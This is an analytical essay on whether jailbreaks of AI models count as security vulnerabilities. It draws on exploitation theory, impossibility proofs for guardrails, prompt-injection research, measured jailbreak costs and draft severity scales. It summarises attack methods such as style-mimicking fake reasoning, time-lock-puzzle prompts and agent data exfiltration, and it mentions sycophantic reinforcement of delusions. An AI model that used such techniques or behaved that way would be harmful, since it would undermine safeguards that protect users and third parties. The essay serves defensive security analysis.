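Thomas Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* gives a precise account of exploitation in computer security that helps explain why the parties couldn't agree. Dullien starts from the premise that nobody can define a flaw in a program without saying what a flawless version would have done. The flawless version is the *intended machine*, a set of states and rules for moving between them as inputs arrive.

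The real program runs on a general-purpose computer, which can be in far more states than the intended machine has. Dullien divides them into three groups that don't overlap:

*Q*<sub>cpu</sub> = *Q*<sub>sane</sub> ∪ *Q*<sub>trans</sub> ∪ *Q*<sub>weird</sub>

Sane states correspond to states of the intended machine, and transitory states occur briefly on the way from one sane state to another. All other states are *weird* states, which correspond to nothing in the intended machine. If an attacker gets the computer into a weird state, the program keeps running, but it operates on data its author never planned for, and the attacker's further inputs steer it. Dullien calls this accidental computer a *weird machine*. Exploitation means getting into a weird state and steering the program from there until it violates a *security property*, which is a statement that is true of the intended machine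 and included in its specification. A malfunction that violates no security property is only a bug.

Dullien's example is a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets and returns a secret only when sent its password. Passwords are 32-bit numbers. The security property is that an attacker who sends *n* inputs gets someone else's secret with a probability of at most *n*/2<sup>32</sup>, which is no better than guessing.

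Dullien then lets the attacker flip one bit of the server's memory. One version of the server stores its pairs in a linked list, where each entry records the location of the next. Flipping a bit in one of those locations makes the server misread where an entry begins, and the attacker can use this error to overwrite another user's password with a predictable number. The attacker then sends that number and receives the secret. A second version uses a plain array, and Dullien proves that flipping a bit there gives the attacker no significant advantage.

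The linked-list attack is clearly a violation. The intended machine has no state in which a stored password turns into a different number, and the attacker succeeds with a higher probability than the security property allows.

The intended machine is much harder to identify for Fable 5. One candidate is the software that runs the neural network, but then no jailbreak would count as an exploit. The software worked correctly here, calculating the probability of each next token in the same way for "review the code" and "fix this code" and never entering a weird state. The same would be true if somebody talked the model into explaining a nerve agent.

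The other candidate is the assistant that Anthropic meant to offer, whose states include "has repaired a user's insecure code". Anthropic described this assistant in prose, so there is no list of its states that someone can check.

Ordinary software often lacks such a list as well. Dullien acknowledges that programmers frequently work from a highly incomplete specification or none at all. Memory bugs are still clearly bugs because every reasonable way of completing the specification would forbid them. No sensible specification would allow the server to overwrite passwords at random. The nerve agent case is clear for the same reason, even though the rule is in prose.

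"Fix this code" is different because reasonable people disagree about how to fill in the specification. Moussouris would include repairing security flaws among the intended states. The government would presumably exclude any answer that gives strangers Mythos-level skill at finding flaws. Anthropic's version is the oddest, because the company had little objection to the answer but still wanted the classifier to block requests of that kind as a precaution.

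Dullien's definition also makes a strict rule difficult, because a security property has to be true of the intended machine. Take the rule "Fable 5 never reveals where a program is vulnerable". If the intended machine also repairs vulnerable programs, the rule is false, because comparing the original and repaired programs reveals the flaw. The rule therefore can't be a security property that a user could violate. Anthropic would have to give up the repairs or weaken the rule.

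I think this is a stronger argument for Moussouris's conclusion than the point about defensive intent, because it holds even if the user is an attacker. But it doesn't cover the exploit demonstration, because a model can repair a program without writing code that attacks it, even if the repair is then harder to test.

### What a definite rule would need

A rule about what the model gives people would be more definite than one about how they ask. Trail of Bits' *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird* (2018) uses the term "loose contract" for code that does its intended job but also permits unintended state changes. Fable 5's safeguards were similarly loose because they blocked a request to review code but allowed another that produced much of the same information. A ban on writing working exploits for flaws in real software would be tighter, permitting Amazon's patches but forbidding exploit demonstrations,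 even one that Haiku 4.5 could have written. How much a breach of that ban matters is a separate question, for which Anthropic has proposed a severity scale.

The developer would also have to say whether the safety margin is part of the rule. Railway stations paint a yellow line some way back from the platform edge. Someone who steps just over it is in little danger but has still broken the station's rule, because the station has told passengers not to cross the line. Anthropic had told users that its classifiers would block some harmless requests, but not whether getting such a request through counted as a violation. Its help pages now say that it wants the safeguards to block "only genuinely risky requests", which suggests that it sees the margin as a temporary drawback rather than something users are obliged to respect.

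A clearly worded rule can also be hard to apply because it depends on facts that are hard to establish. Under "Repair only code that belongs to the user," a model looking at pasted code usually can't tell who owns it. Compliance with "Give no more help than other public models" can be determined at any given time, but that takes a round of testing, and the result changes whenever a competitor releases something better.

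Whether a rule was broken also depends on the date. A prompt that was a borderline case on 9 June was an obvious one to block by 1 July, because Anthropic had trained a classifier against it in between. The government's licence requirement began with Lutnick's letter, three days after the release. Mowshowitz noted in mid-June that no White House official seemed to have criticised the release itself, only the failure to withdraw the model afterwards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes a standing process in which government testers reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on other models and assess its severity before anyone decides how to respond. That would help with the evidence, but the testers would still need to know what the model was supposed to refuse.

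Anthropic has shown with biology that it can write more careful rules. It launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, setting out harmless uses in detail and asking internal and external experts for comments. Equivalent rules for cybersecurity would have to state whether Fable 5 may repair a security flaw in code whose owner it can't identify, and whether it may write an exploit to test the repair.

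## Can it be fixed, and does that decide the label?

Even if Anthropic wrote a perfectly clear rule about repairing code, somebody would probably find a prompt that got Fable 5 to break it. Some people see this as a reason not to call jailbreaks vulnerabilities at all, because they reserve that word for flaws a vendor can patch. Transluce's policy makes a feasible fix one of its conditions, and Google gives the difficulty of fully preventing jailbreaks as a reason for excluding them. The argument is roughly this:

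1. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can fix.
2. Nobody can fix jailbreaks.
3. Therefore jailbreaks are not vulnerabilities.

Some models now resist attacks that work well on competing models, so trying to fix jailbreaks isn't pointless, even though several researchers have published proofs that seem to show nobody can fix them.

### What the impossibility proofs establish

Glukhov and colleagues start from Rice's theorem: if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it behaves that way. Chatbots can write programs, so no filter could always tell which of those programs are harmful. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length. They add that checking what a program does is also hard in practice, and give virus detection as an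 example, but people still find virus scanners worth running.

Their result about shared codes does cover texts of limited length. Let Σ<sup>*n*</sup> be the set of all texts of up to *n* tokens, and let *P* be the set that the developer permits. Suppose *y* is a forbidden text and *z* a permitted one. Some reversible code turns *y* into *z*, and a reader who can undo that code gets the content of *y* out of *z*. A filter that judges meaning would then have to forbid *z* as well. Since the filter can't know which codes a reader knows, the same reasoning applies to every permitted text, which leaves only two possibilities:

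*P* = ∅ or *P* = Σ<sup>*n*</sup>

In other words, the developer must forbid everything or permit everything.

This result assumes that the model can apply whatever code the user describes. It also treats a text as forbidden if its reader might be able to decode it into something forbidden, a standard so strict that it could rule out even a cookbook. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers usually don't know in advance which texts a filter will permit, so they can't choose a code that turns a weapons recipe into a particular harmless poem. They would need a general-purpose code, and a developer could block answers that its filter can't read, though this would inconvenience some honest users.

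Apostol Vassilev, the first-named author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, argues more broadly that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Vassilev's proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The journal IEEE Security & Privacy published it in May 2026.

The proof follows a version of Gödel's theorem by Gregory Chaitin. It uses the statement "no program of *n* bits or fewer prints the prompt *x*". Only finitely many programs are that short, and there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose a program searches for a proof of this statement about some forbidden prompt, and prints the prompt when it finds one. Most of this program has a fixed length, and writing down *n* takes only about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, so for large *n* the whole program is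 shorter than *n* bits. If the search succeeded, a short program would have printed a prompt that no short program can print. The search must therefore fail, so the statement is true of some prompts but no checker can confirm it.

That reasoning is standard, but the unprovable statement is about how complex a prompt is, whereas a guardrail has to detect whether a prompt is dangerous. Connecting the two requires a further argument. For example, nobody can evade a filter that blocks every prompt, though such a filter is useless. The claim about jailbreaks must therefore be about guardrails that leave the model useful, but the proof doesn't take usefulness into account. This proof alone doesn't establish Vassilev's conclusion, though the conclusion may well be true.

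Other results do take usefulness into account. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) offers a proof that no defence wrapped around a model eliminates all failures if the defence is continuous and preserves the model's usefulness. Continuity means, roughly, that the defence treats similar prompts similarly. A filter that blocks one prompt and passes a nearly identical one seems to fall outside this result.

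*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines filters that must let innocent prompts through. In its construction, a prompt hides harmful instructions in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic tool that locks a message quickly but takes a long computation to open. The model has time to open the puzzle, but a much faster filter does not, and can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. A developer could make the filter as powerful as the model, but would then have to align the filter.

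Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way. Their result also depends on cryptographic assumptions and on the filter having no access to the model's internal activity. They conclude that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement. That conclusion gives some support to people who blame jailbreaks on the model's values, since it suggests a filter can't fully make up for a model's bad judgement. But some newer safeguards do read the model's internal activity, so the theorem doesn't cover them. OpenAI added classifiers of this kind for GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse.

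None of these proofs establishes how much an attack costs. A jailbreak that costs $50 to find and one that costs $50 million are equally good counterexamples to perfect security, but a small criminal gang could afford only the first. Vassilev points out that attackers can't use the proof to construct a jailbreak. In NIST's June 2026 announcement, Vassilev therefore recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails against them, and preparing to limit the damage when one succeeds. The goal is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford.

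### Why models mix up their sources

Programmers found a complete fix for SQL injection attacks, which misleads some people into hoping for one for prompt injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025.

Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the typed text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model instead receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text, and predicts the next token from all of it. Developers can train a model to favour the owner's instructions, or mark the email as data, but both methods try to add a distinction that the technology doesn't inherently make. David C therefore thinks that prompt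 injection may never be completely fixed.

Developers put tags around each piece of text to show whether it comes from the user, a web page or the model's own earlier reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how well these tags work in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They put identical passages inside different tags and trained probes to identify each passage's tag from a model's internal activity. Because only the tags differed, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

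The researchers then applied the probes to an ordinary conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's reasoning scored an average of 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when everything was tagged as the user's words. The tags made almost no difference, so the model was evidently relying on how the text sounded.

An attacker can control how a text sounds. Ye and colleagues wrote fake reasoning in a model's own style and added it to harmful requests. The attack's average success rate fell from 61% to 10% once they removed the style. Absurd reasons for complying worked about as well as plausible ones. In a separate test, they made 1,000 attempts to get an AI agent to send out a private file. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command was scored by the probes as least like the user's words, and 70% of the time when it was scored as most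 like them.

Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist known attacks mostly by memorising them, which leaves developers fixing new attacks one at a time. A model that reliably recognised where text came from could ignore commands in a web page however the attacker phrased them.

Their evidence is limited because they used the probes on only four models, all much smaller than today's leading ones, and the newest models they attacked belonged to the GPT-5 family. They also note that jailbreaking is broader than prompt injection. Someone who gets weapons advice by putting the request in a story doesn't have to imitate anyone, so a model that always identified the speaker correctly might still comply.

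### What effort has bought

In July 2026 FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave heads, estimated how much it would cost to jailbreak four leading models. To do this, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) assembled 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker chose another 500.

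They tried every combination on a few harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, and dropped the combinations that mostly failed. They tested the rest on a larger set of requests, then tested those still left on 72 requests in each field. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one field.

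| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). All the costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a terrorist would pay. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which cost more to run but can work particularly well against the strongest models. They also did not check whether the dangerous answers were accurate.

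A model could hold up in this test and still be jailbroken. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, for example, report a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is less clear whether Fable 5 has been broken. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have broken the model shortly after its June launch, but Anthropic said that this was not a real jailbreak.

Still, this is a large change from 2025, when FAR.AI found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 (*Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, 2025). Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered defences. Some of that work involved outsiders. OpenAI, for example, gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards and let it switch some of them off to look for universal jailbreaks in the biology protections.

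The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a FAR.AI talk, attributed progress in defending models against misuse to effort and investment. The speaker had not seen evidence that the main cause was smarter models understanding when someone was misusing them, as people had once hoped. The speaker also said that FAR.AI had still jailbroken every model it had tried to test. Gleave, who has worked on such attacks for a decade, was until recently "fairly bearish" about defences against misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

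Attackers can still break newer models, though often not easily. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with a weapon. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it is 5.7% and 6.2%. In a public contest Gray Swan held in late November 2026, attackers broke the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, in 11.4%.

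A rate of 1.4% sounds low, but attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards in 50 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.014)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.51.

In reality, attempts by the same person are not independent, and a developer that monitors accounts may ban the attacker long before the fiftieth attempt. A single success is also less useful to an attacker than one of FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the requests in a field.

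The developers' own figures support the same conclusion. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the Astra line, refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol still held up against all of FAR.AI's combinations. OpenAI presents its figure as a measure of the model's own refusals, while FAR.AI tested the finished service, including any classifiers around the model. The classifiers probably stopped much of what the model would have answered. OpenAI's test prompts may also have been harder.

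Some of this robustness makes the models less useful to honest users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. FAR.AI's scores depend only on harmful requests, so a model that refused every biology question would have scored very well in that field. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, but had again chosen a wide safety margin. It says the classifiers make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch. Anyone who calls jailbreaks fixable should say how much usefulness they would give up for the fix.

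### One bug or a whole class of bugs?

A flaw that can't be fixed still seems to count as a vulnerability. Software as a whole is never free of bugs, but each exploitable bug is still a vulnerability. Shirey defines vulnerabilities without mentioning fixes and explicitly allows for ones that an owner decides to tolerate. David C calls prompt injection a "class of vulnerability" while arguing that it may never go away.

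Even for people who do accept it, the argument confuses two meanings of "jailbreaks". The proofs are about the whole class, and their conclusion is that some jailbreak will always remain. A person who writes to a vendor is usually reporting one jailbreak, which the vendor may well be able to fix. After the Amazon report, for instance, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

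A single jailbreak is harder to define than a single bug. An ordinary bug usually has a location, such as a line of code that fails to check a password. A programmer can correct the line and show that the flaw is gone. A jailbreak might be a particular prompt, a technique that many prompts share, or the model's general tendency to comply when it should refuse.

Counting every working prompt as a separate flaw gives silly results. FAR.AI's expert found 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, but few engineers would open 385 separate bug reports. Timm and colleagues think that expert attacks mostly exploited the same weak points as random ones. As evidence, they ranked the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five fields by how often attacks succeeded, once for random attacks and once for expert attacks, and the two rankings were very similar (correlation 0.93). This suggests that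 Grok had far fewer underlying weaknesses than working prompts.

Patching a single prompt also achieves little. Timm and colleagues expected prompts copied word for word from the internet to work poorly, because developers block the ones that circulate widely. So they wrote a new version of each prompt based on the same idea, and many of these worked.

A technique is a more sensible unit because it is specific enough for a developer to reproduce and defend against, and it can keep working from one model to the next. OpenAI checks that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, much as programmers rerun old tests to make sure a bug hasn't come back. A fix can also cover a whole subject. The expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, although the newer model did no better in the other four fields.

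A jailbreak technique is fairly similar to a single bug, while a model's general tendency to comply with unwanted requests is like a class of bugs with no known fix. The comparison with a single bug is imperfect because a parameterised query completely removes a SQL injection hole, whereas a classifier usually just makes a jailbreak technique work less often. Security engineers deal with partial fixes too. David C advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection, for instance by giving a model that reads a stranger's email no more privileges than the stranger has. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, it should consider not using a language model for that job.

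Being fixable doesn't make something a security flaw, either. An early version of Claude Opus 4 would obey harmful system prompts. Anthropic largely fixed this, but treated it as an alignment problem. OpenAI could presumably fix a bot that writes three haiku instead of one, but nobody would consider the bot's mistake a security flaw.

Fixability matters more for deciding what to do about a report than for choosing its label. Transluce asks whether a particular flaw has a feasible fix, while Google's remark concerns jailbreaks in general, so both can be right. Even if Google will never stop every jailbreak, it may be able to stop one that works on three quarters of requests about chemical weapons. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness that FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist. The general difficulty of preventing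 jailbreaks was therefore a poor excuse for the results of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, especially as two competitors had withstood all 1,500 of the same combinations.

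## How severity is scored

A vendor that accepts a jailbreak report has to decide how urgently to act on it. Security teams usually start with a severity score, but people disagree about what that score should measure for jailbreaks. Some scores measure how badly the system failed, for example how often attacks got past its safeguards. Others measure how much the model's answer adds to what attackers could already do. These two approaches can rate the same jailbreak very differently.

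### What CVSS measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0.0 to 10.0. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) lists the main factors in version 3.1, which is still more widely used than the newer 4.0. Some describe how hard the flaw is to exploit: how the attacker reaches it, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a victim has to do something. The others describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and whether it spreads beyond the flawed component.

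The calculation of damage starts from

1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*),

where *C*, *I* and *A* stand for the three kinds of loss. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. Take the assistant that emails its owner's files to a stranger. Suppose the attack is simple, works over the internet and needs neither an account nor a click from the victim. If the only damage is a high loss of confidentiality within that one system, the score is 7.5.

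When a chatbot explains a nerve agent to the person who asked, there is no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, so CVSS gives the flaw a score of 0.0 however easy it is to exploit. Like the boundary test, CVSS counts damage to systems and their data but not harm to people outside them.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July 2026, as it brought Fable 5 back after the export controls. It wanted developers and governments to have consistent terms for discussing how dangerous a jailbreak is. The planned standard concerns a jailbreak's outcomes and impact, not just whether one is possible, as Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) notes. The draft has four axes:

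| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and information | Existing tools offer the same help | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
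| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain measures how much hacking expertise a jailbreak gives an attacker, while ease of weaponization measures how little skill with language models the attacker needs to use it. A jailbreak could produce output that impresses professional hackers but take an expert prompter a week to get working. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain because the attacker needs hacking expertise to pick out the few good answers.

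Anthropic adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level: None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, which Anthropic also calls "Informational".

Because the scores are added, a well-known technique that helps attackers a little could get the same total as a secret one that helps them a lot. Publishing a technique also raises its score, even though the model hasn't changed.

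The assessor may raise the calculated level if the rubric seems to underestimate the danger, but may not lower it. One reason to raise it is a single very dangerous output, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable. Another is a jailbreak that creates a much greater risk when combined with other known problems.

The assessor may also raise the level if the developer cannot fix the jailbreak soon, whereas Transluce's policy excludes such a flaw from its security category.

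### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in popular logging software that let attackers run their own code on a huge number of servers. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find this flaw, and works out how severe the jailbreak would be at different times.

In the two versions set in December 2021, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. The jailbreak therefore gives an attacker something new, so scoring continues to the other axes and the jailbreak is rated more severe. In the version set today, the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The capability gain is therefore 0, so scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, regardless of how easy or widely known the technique is.

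The model does the same thing each time, but in Anthropic's words, "the level changes because the baseline moved". A later assessment can give a lower level, so the rule against lowering a level must apply only within a single assessment.

Log4Shell itself has had a CVSS base score of 10.0 since 2021. That score rates the flaw in the logging software, while Anthropic's scale rates a jailbreak that helps someone find it. Still, the contrast shows how much Anthropic's scale depends on the date.

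### Severity that depends on rivals

On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak of one company's model can become less severe because a competitor releases a better model. The same comparison affects what Fable 5 is supposed to refuse. Anthropic treats finding vulnerabilities as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find them, and as low-risk if other models or tools can already identify them. A request can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor's model improves.

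Scoring capability gain makes sense because a government deciding whether to take a model offline at 90 minutes' notice needs to know what attackers would lose. If they could do the same work with several other models, they would lose very little, while defenders would lose a useful tool. The Amazon technique would probably score zero for capability gain on the evidence Anthropic gave, because every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit.

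Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and someone finds a jailbreak for each. If each company counts the other's model as a tool attackers already have, both jailbreaks score zero. Fixing only one would achieve little because attackers could use the other model. Fixing both would take the ability away from them, but a score of zero gives neither company a reason to start. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the choice of baseline, which it calls the "baselining challenge," as an open question that common practices might help to resolve.

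The least guarded capable model can thus lower everyone else's scores. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test at Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing, of six models on 1,849 prompts seeking help with cyber misuse. One open-weight model gave a usable offensive answer to 44% of the prompts, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16% and the best two under 1%. These percentages don't show whether the open model's answers were as good as a jailbroken frontier model's would be.

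Robustness tests avoid the moving baseline by measuring the system alone. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) builds on an earlier version that gave a model a set of prompts, then the same prompts transformed by known jailbreak techniques, to see whether the model's safe behaviour held up. A system that does nothing is "vacuously safe", so the benchmark's designers want people to read safety scores alongside capability scores.

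FAR.AI's leaderboard also measures the system. Timm and colleagues regard any universal jailbreak in a field of severe misuse as a sign that the developer needs better safeguards, whatever rival models can do. They don't directly assess uplift. Earlier research had found that jailbreaking could make a model's answers worse, an effect called the "jailbreak tax", but they cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable. If that holds, jailbreaking a strong model will increasingly give access to its full abilities, and robustness scores will become a better measure of danger.

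Each kind of score suits a different decision. A score based on what a jailbreak adds to the world is the better guide to emergency measures, such as withdrawing a model. It is a poor guide to the quality of a developer's safeguards, because the score can change without the developer doing anything. A company could reasonably give a jailbreak a low CJS level and still treat it as evidence that a classifier needs improvement, particularly if the next model behind that classifier will be more capable.

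### The Frontier Model Forum and other scales

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI developers support, proposed its own CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades them on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble the first three axes of Anthropic's draft, so the idea that severity depends on what an attacker gains has spread beyond one company.

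The Forum is a natural place to look for a common scale. In testimony in June, its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests, was not among them. Outsiders could still apply a published scale to Grok, but SpaceXAI would not have committed to accepting the result.

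The Frontier Model Forum's members had already put jailbreaks in a security category for some purposes. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information with one another about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks as an example under the heading "Vulnerabilities, weaknesses, and exploitable flaws". Google and Meta are both members, yet both exclude jailbreaks from their own public vulnerability disclosure programmes.

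OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) covers much more than jailbreaks, including data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data) and agents whose goals diverge from their owners'. The project is focusing first on the risks of AI agents. Resilient Cyber, whose writer is a founding member of the project, describes version 0.8 as a numerical system with an online calculator. CJS instead starts from what an attacker gains in cybersecurity, so it is the more obvious choice for disputes like the one over "fix this code". AIVSS seems more useful to a firm that runs an AI agent and wants to compare a jailbreak with its other security problems.

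Mozilla's 0DIN programme has also developed a numerical score for comparing jailbreak methods across models, topics and scenarios. The first dimension in its *Jailbreak Evaluation* is a technique's "blast radius", or its impact across models. A technique that works on many companies' products would score high on this dimension, even if each company considered its own case minor.

Scale AI's method scores both the request and the answer. Graders score the request first, without seeing the answer, because a dangerous answer can make the same request look more malicious than a harmless one would. They then score the answer's uplift by what the user would still have to supply. Working code scores higher than an explanation because the user only has to find a target, not write the code as well. This measure of uplift doesn't obviously change when a competitor releases a better model.

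The two scores determine whether a finding is medium, high or critical. For example, Oathout and colleagues rate the same working scanner as medium if the user asked to check their own code, and as critical if the user named a target. An ordinary scanner would probably be CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale in both cases, because anyone can download one. Scale AI's rating is useful to a developer who wants the model to notice bad intentions, but it could overstate how much the scanner helped the criminal.

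### Developers grading themselves

A developer has an interest in giving its own failures low scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers dispute the severity of what FAR.AI reports, even though it is an established organisation. Resilient Cyber adds that a scale maintained by the companies it grades will have trouble earning trust.

Capability gain is the score most open to wishful thinking, because a developer who tests a jailbreak only on easy code will find that weaker models do just as well. A score of zero for capability gain also ends the assessment.

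In its defence, Anthropic has published the draft and invited criticism, so outsiders can challenge a score axis by axis instead of arguing about whether a jailbreak is "bad". The rule that assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it also helps, though it does nothing if the original scores are too low. Neither measure replaces an outside grader. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). How far that would answer the objection depends on who controls the body.

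### What the model can reach

Resilient Cyber also objects that Anthropic's axes leave out what the jailbroken model has access to. The same technique is a much bigger problem in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. Anthropic can reply that it doesn't know how every customer has connected its model, so customers have to factor in access themselves. Resilient Cyber accepts that customers will have to do some of this work but doubts that most will, because most organisations never adjusted CVSS scores to their own circumstances.

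For agents, testers can instead grade the actions taken. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a scale from L0 to L6 that rates the worst action in an agent's record. An agent gets L0 if it ignores a planted instruction, and L6 if it sends data to an outside address and then deletes the sent message, because the deletion makes the first step worse. On AgentDojo, a set of tests for AI agents, one defence had an attack success rate of zero, but that yes-or-no score missed an action that reached data or systems outside the agent's task.

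This scale works well for an assistant that emails files to a stranger. It is much less useful when the harm comes from an answer, because explaining a nerve agent involves no action on anyone's system.

### Scores and deadlines

Another objection is that a CVSS score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet, or whether attackers can automate the attack. According to Resilient Cyber, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has for this reason replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a decision framework called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, under directive BOD 26-04. Resilient Cyber also cites research that found choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

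Federal agencies have moved away from using CVSS scores to set deadlines, but Anthropic offers its scale, which is modeled on CVSS, as a common language and not as a timetable for repairs. Two of the scale's axes also concern how soon a jailbreak could become a real problem, which is part of what critics found missing from CVSS.

No axis records whether attackers are already using the technique, though. Evidence that a terrorist group had adopted a jailbreak wouldn't by itself change the capability gain or breadth, so it would affect the severity level mainly through the assessor's discretion. Security teams can supplement CVSS with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would need good records of real attacks, but few jailbreaks reach a public database.

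### Harms that build up slowly

Scales designed for cyberattacks or weapons are poorly suited to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Suppose a chatbot agrees for months with a lonely user's delusions, although its developer trained it to challenge them gently. This unwanted compliance may do terrible harm, but there is no attacker, so it makes no sense to score how far the model takes an attacker beyond existing tools. CVSS would give it 0.0, because no system has lost any data.

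*AIRA-F* is a draft scoring framework meant to fill this gap. Its writer, who admits to having no security background, likens scoring AI risks with CVSS to rating painkillers with a nutrition label. The framework rates AI risks on seven dimensions, using four-point scores and giving extra weight to more severe harms. It emphasises human safety, mental health and vulnerable people.

Anthropic could fairly answer that it never meant a cyber scale to cover loneliness, but a company that ranks all its reports by such scores will put reports of delusions last. Slow harms probably need a different kind of measurement. One flattering answer is usually harmless, and the damage depends on how often the model flatters, how long people keep talking to it and how vulnerable they are. A developer can learn more about this damage by following many users over several months than by scoring a single conversation.

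## What each label does to disclosure and bug bounties

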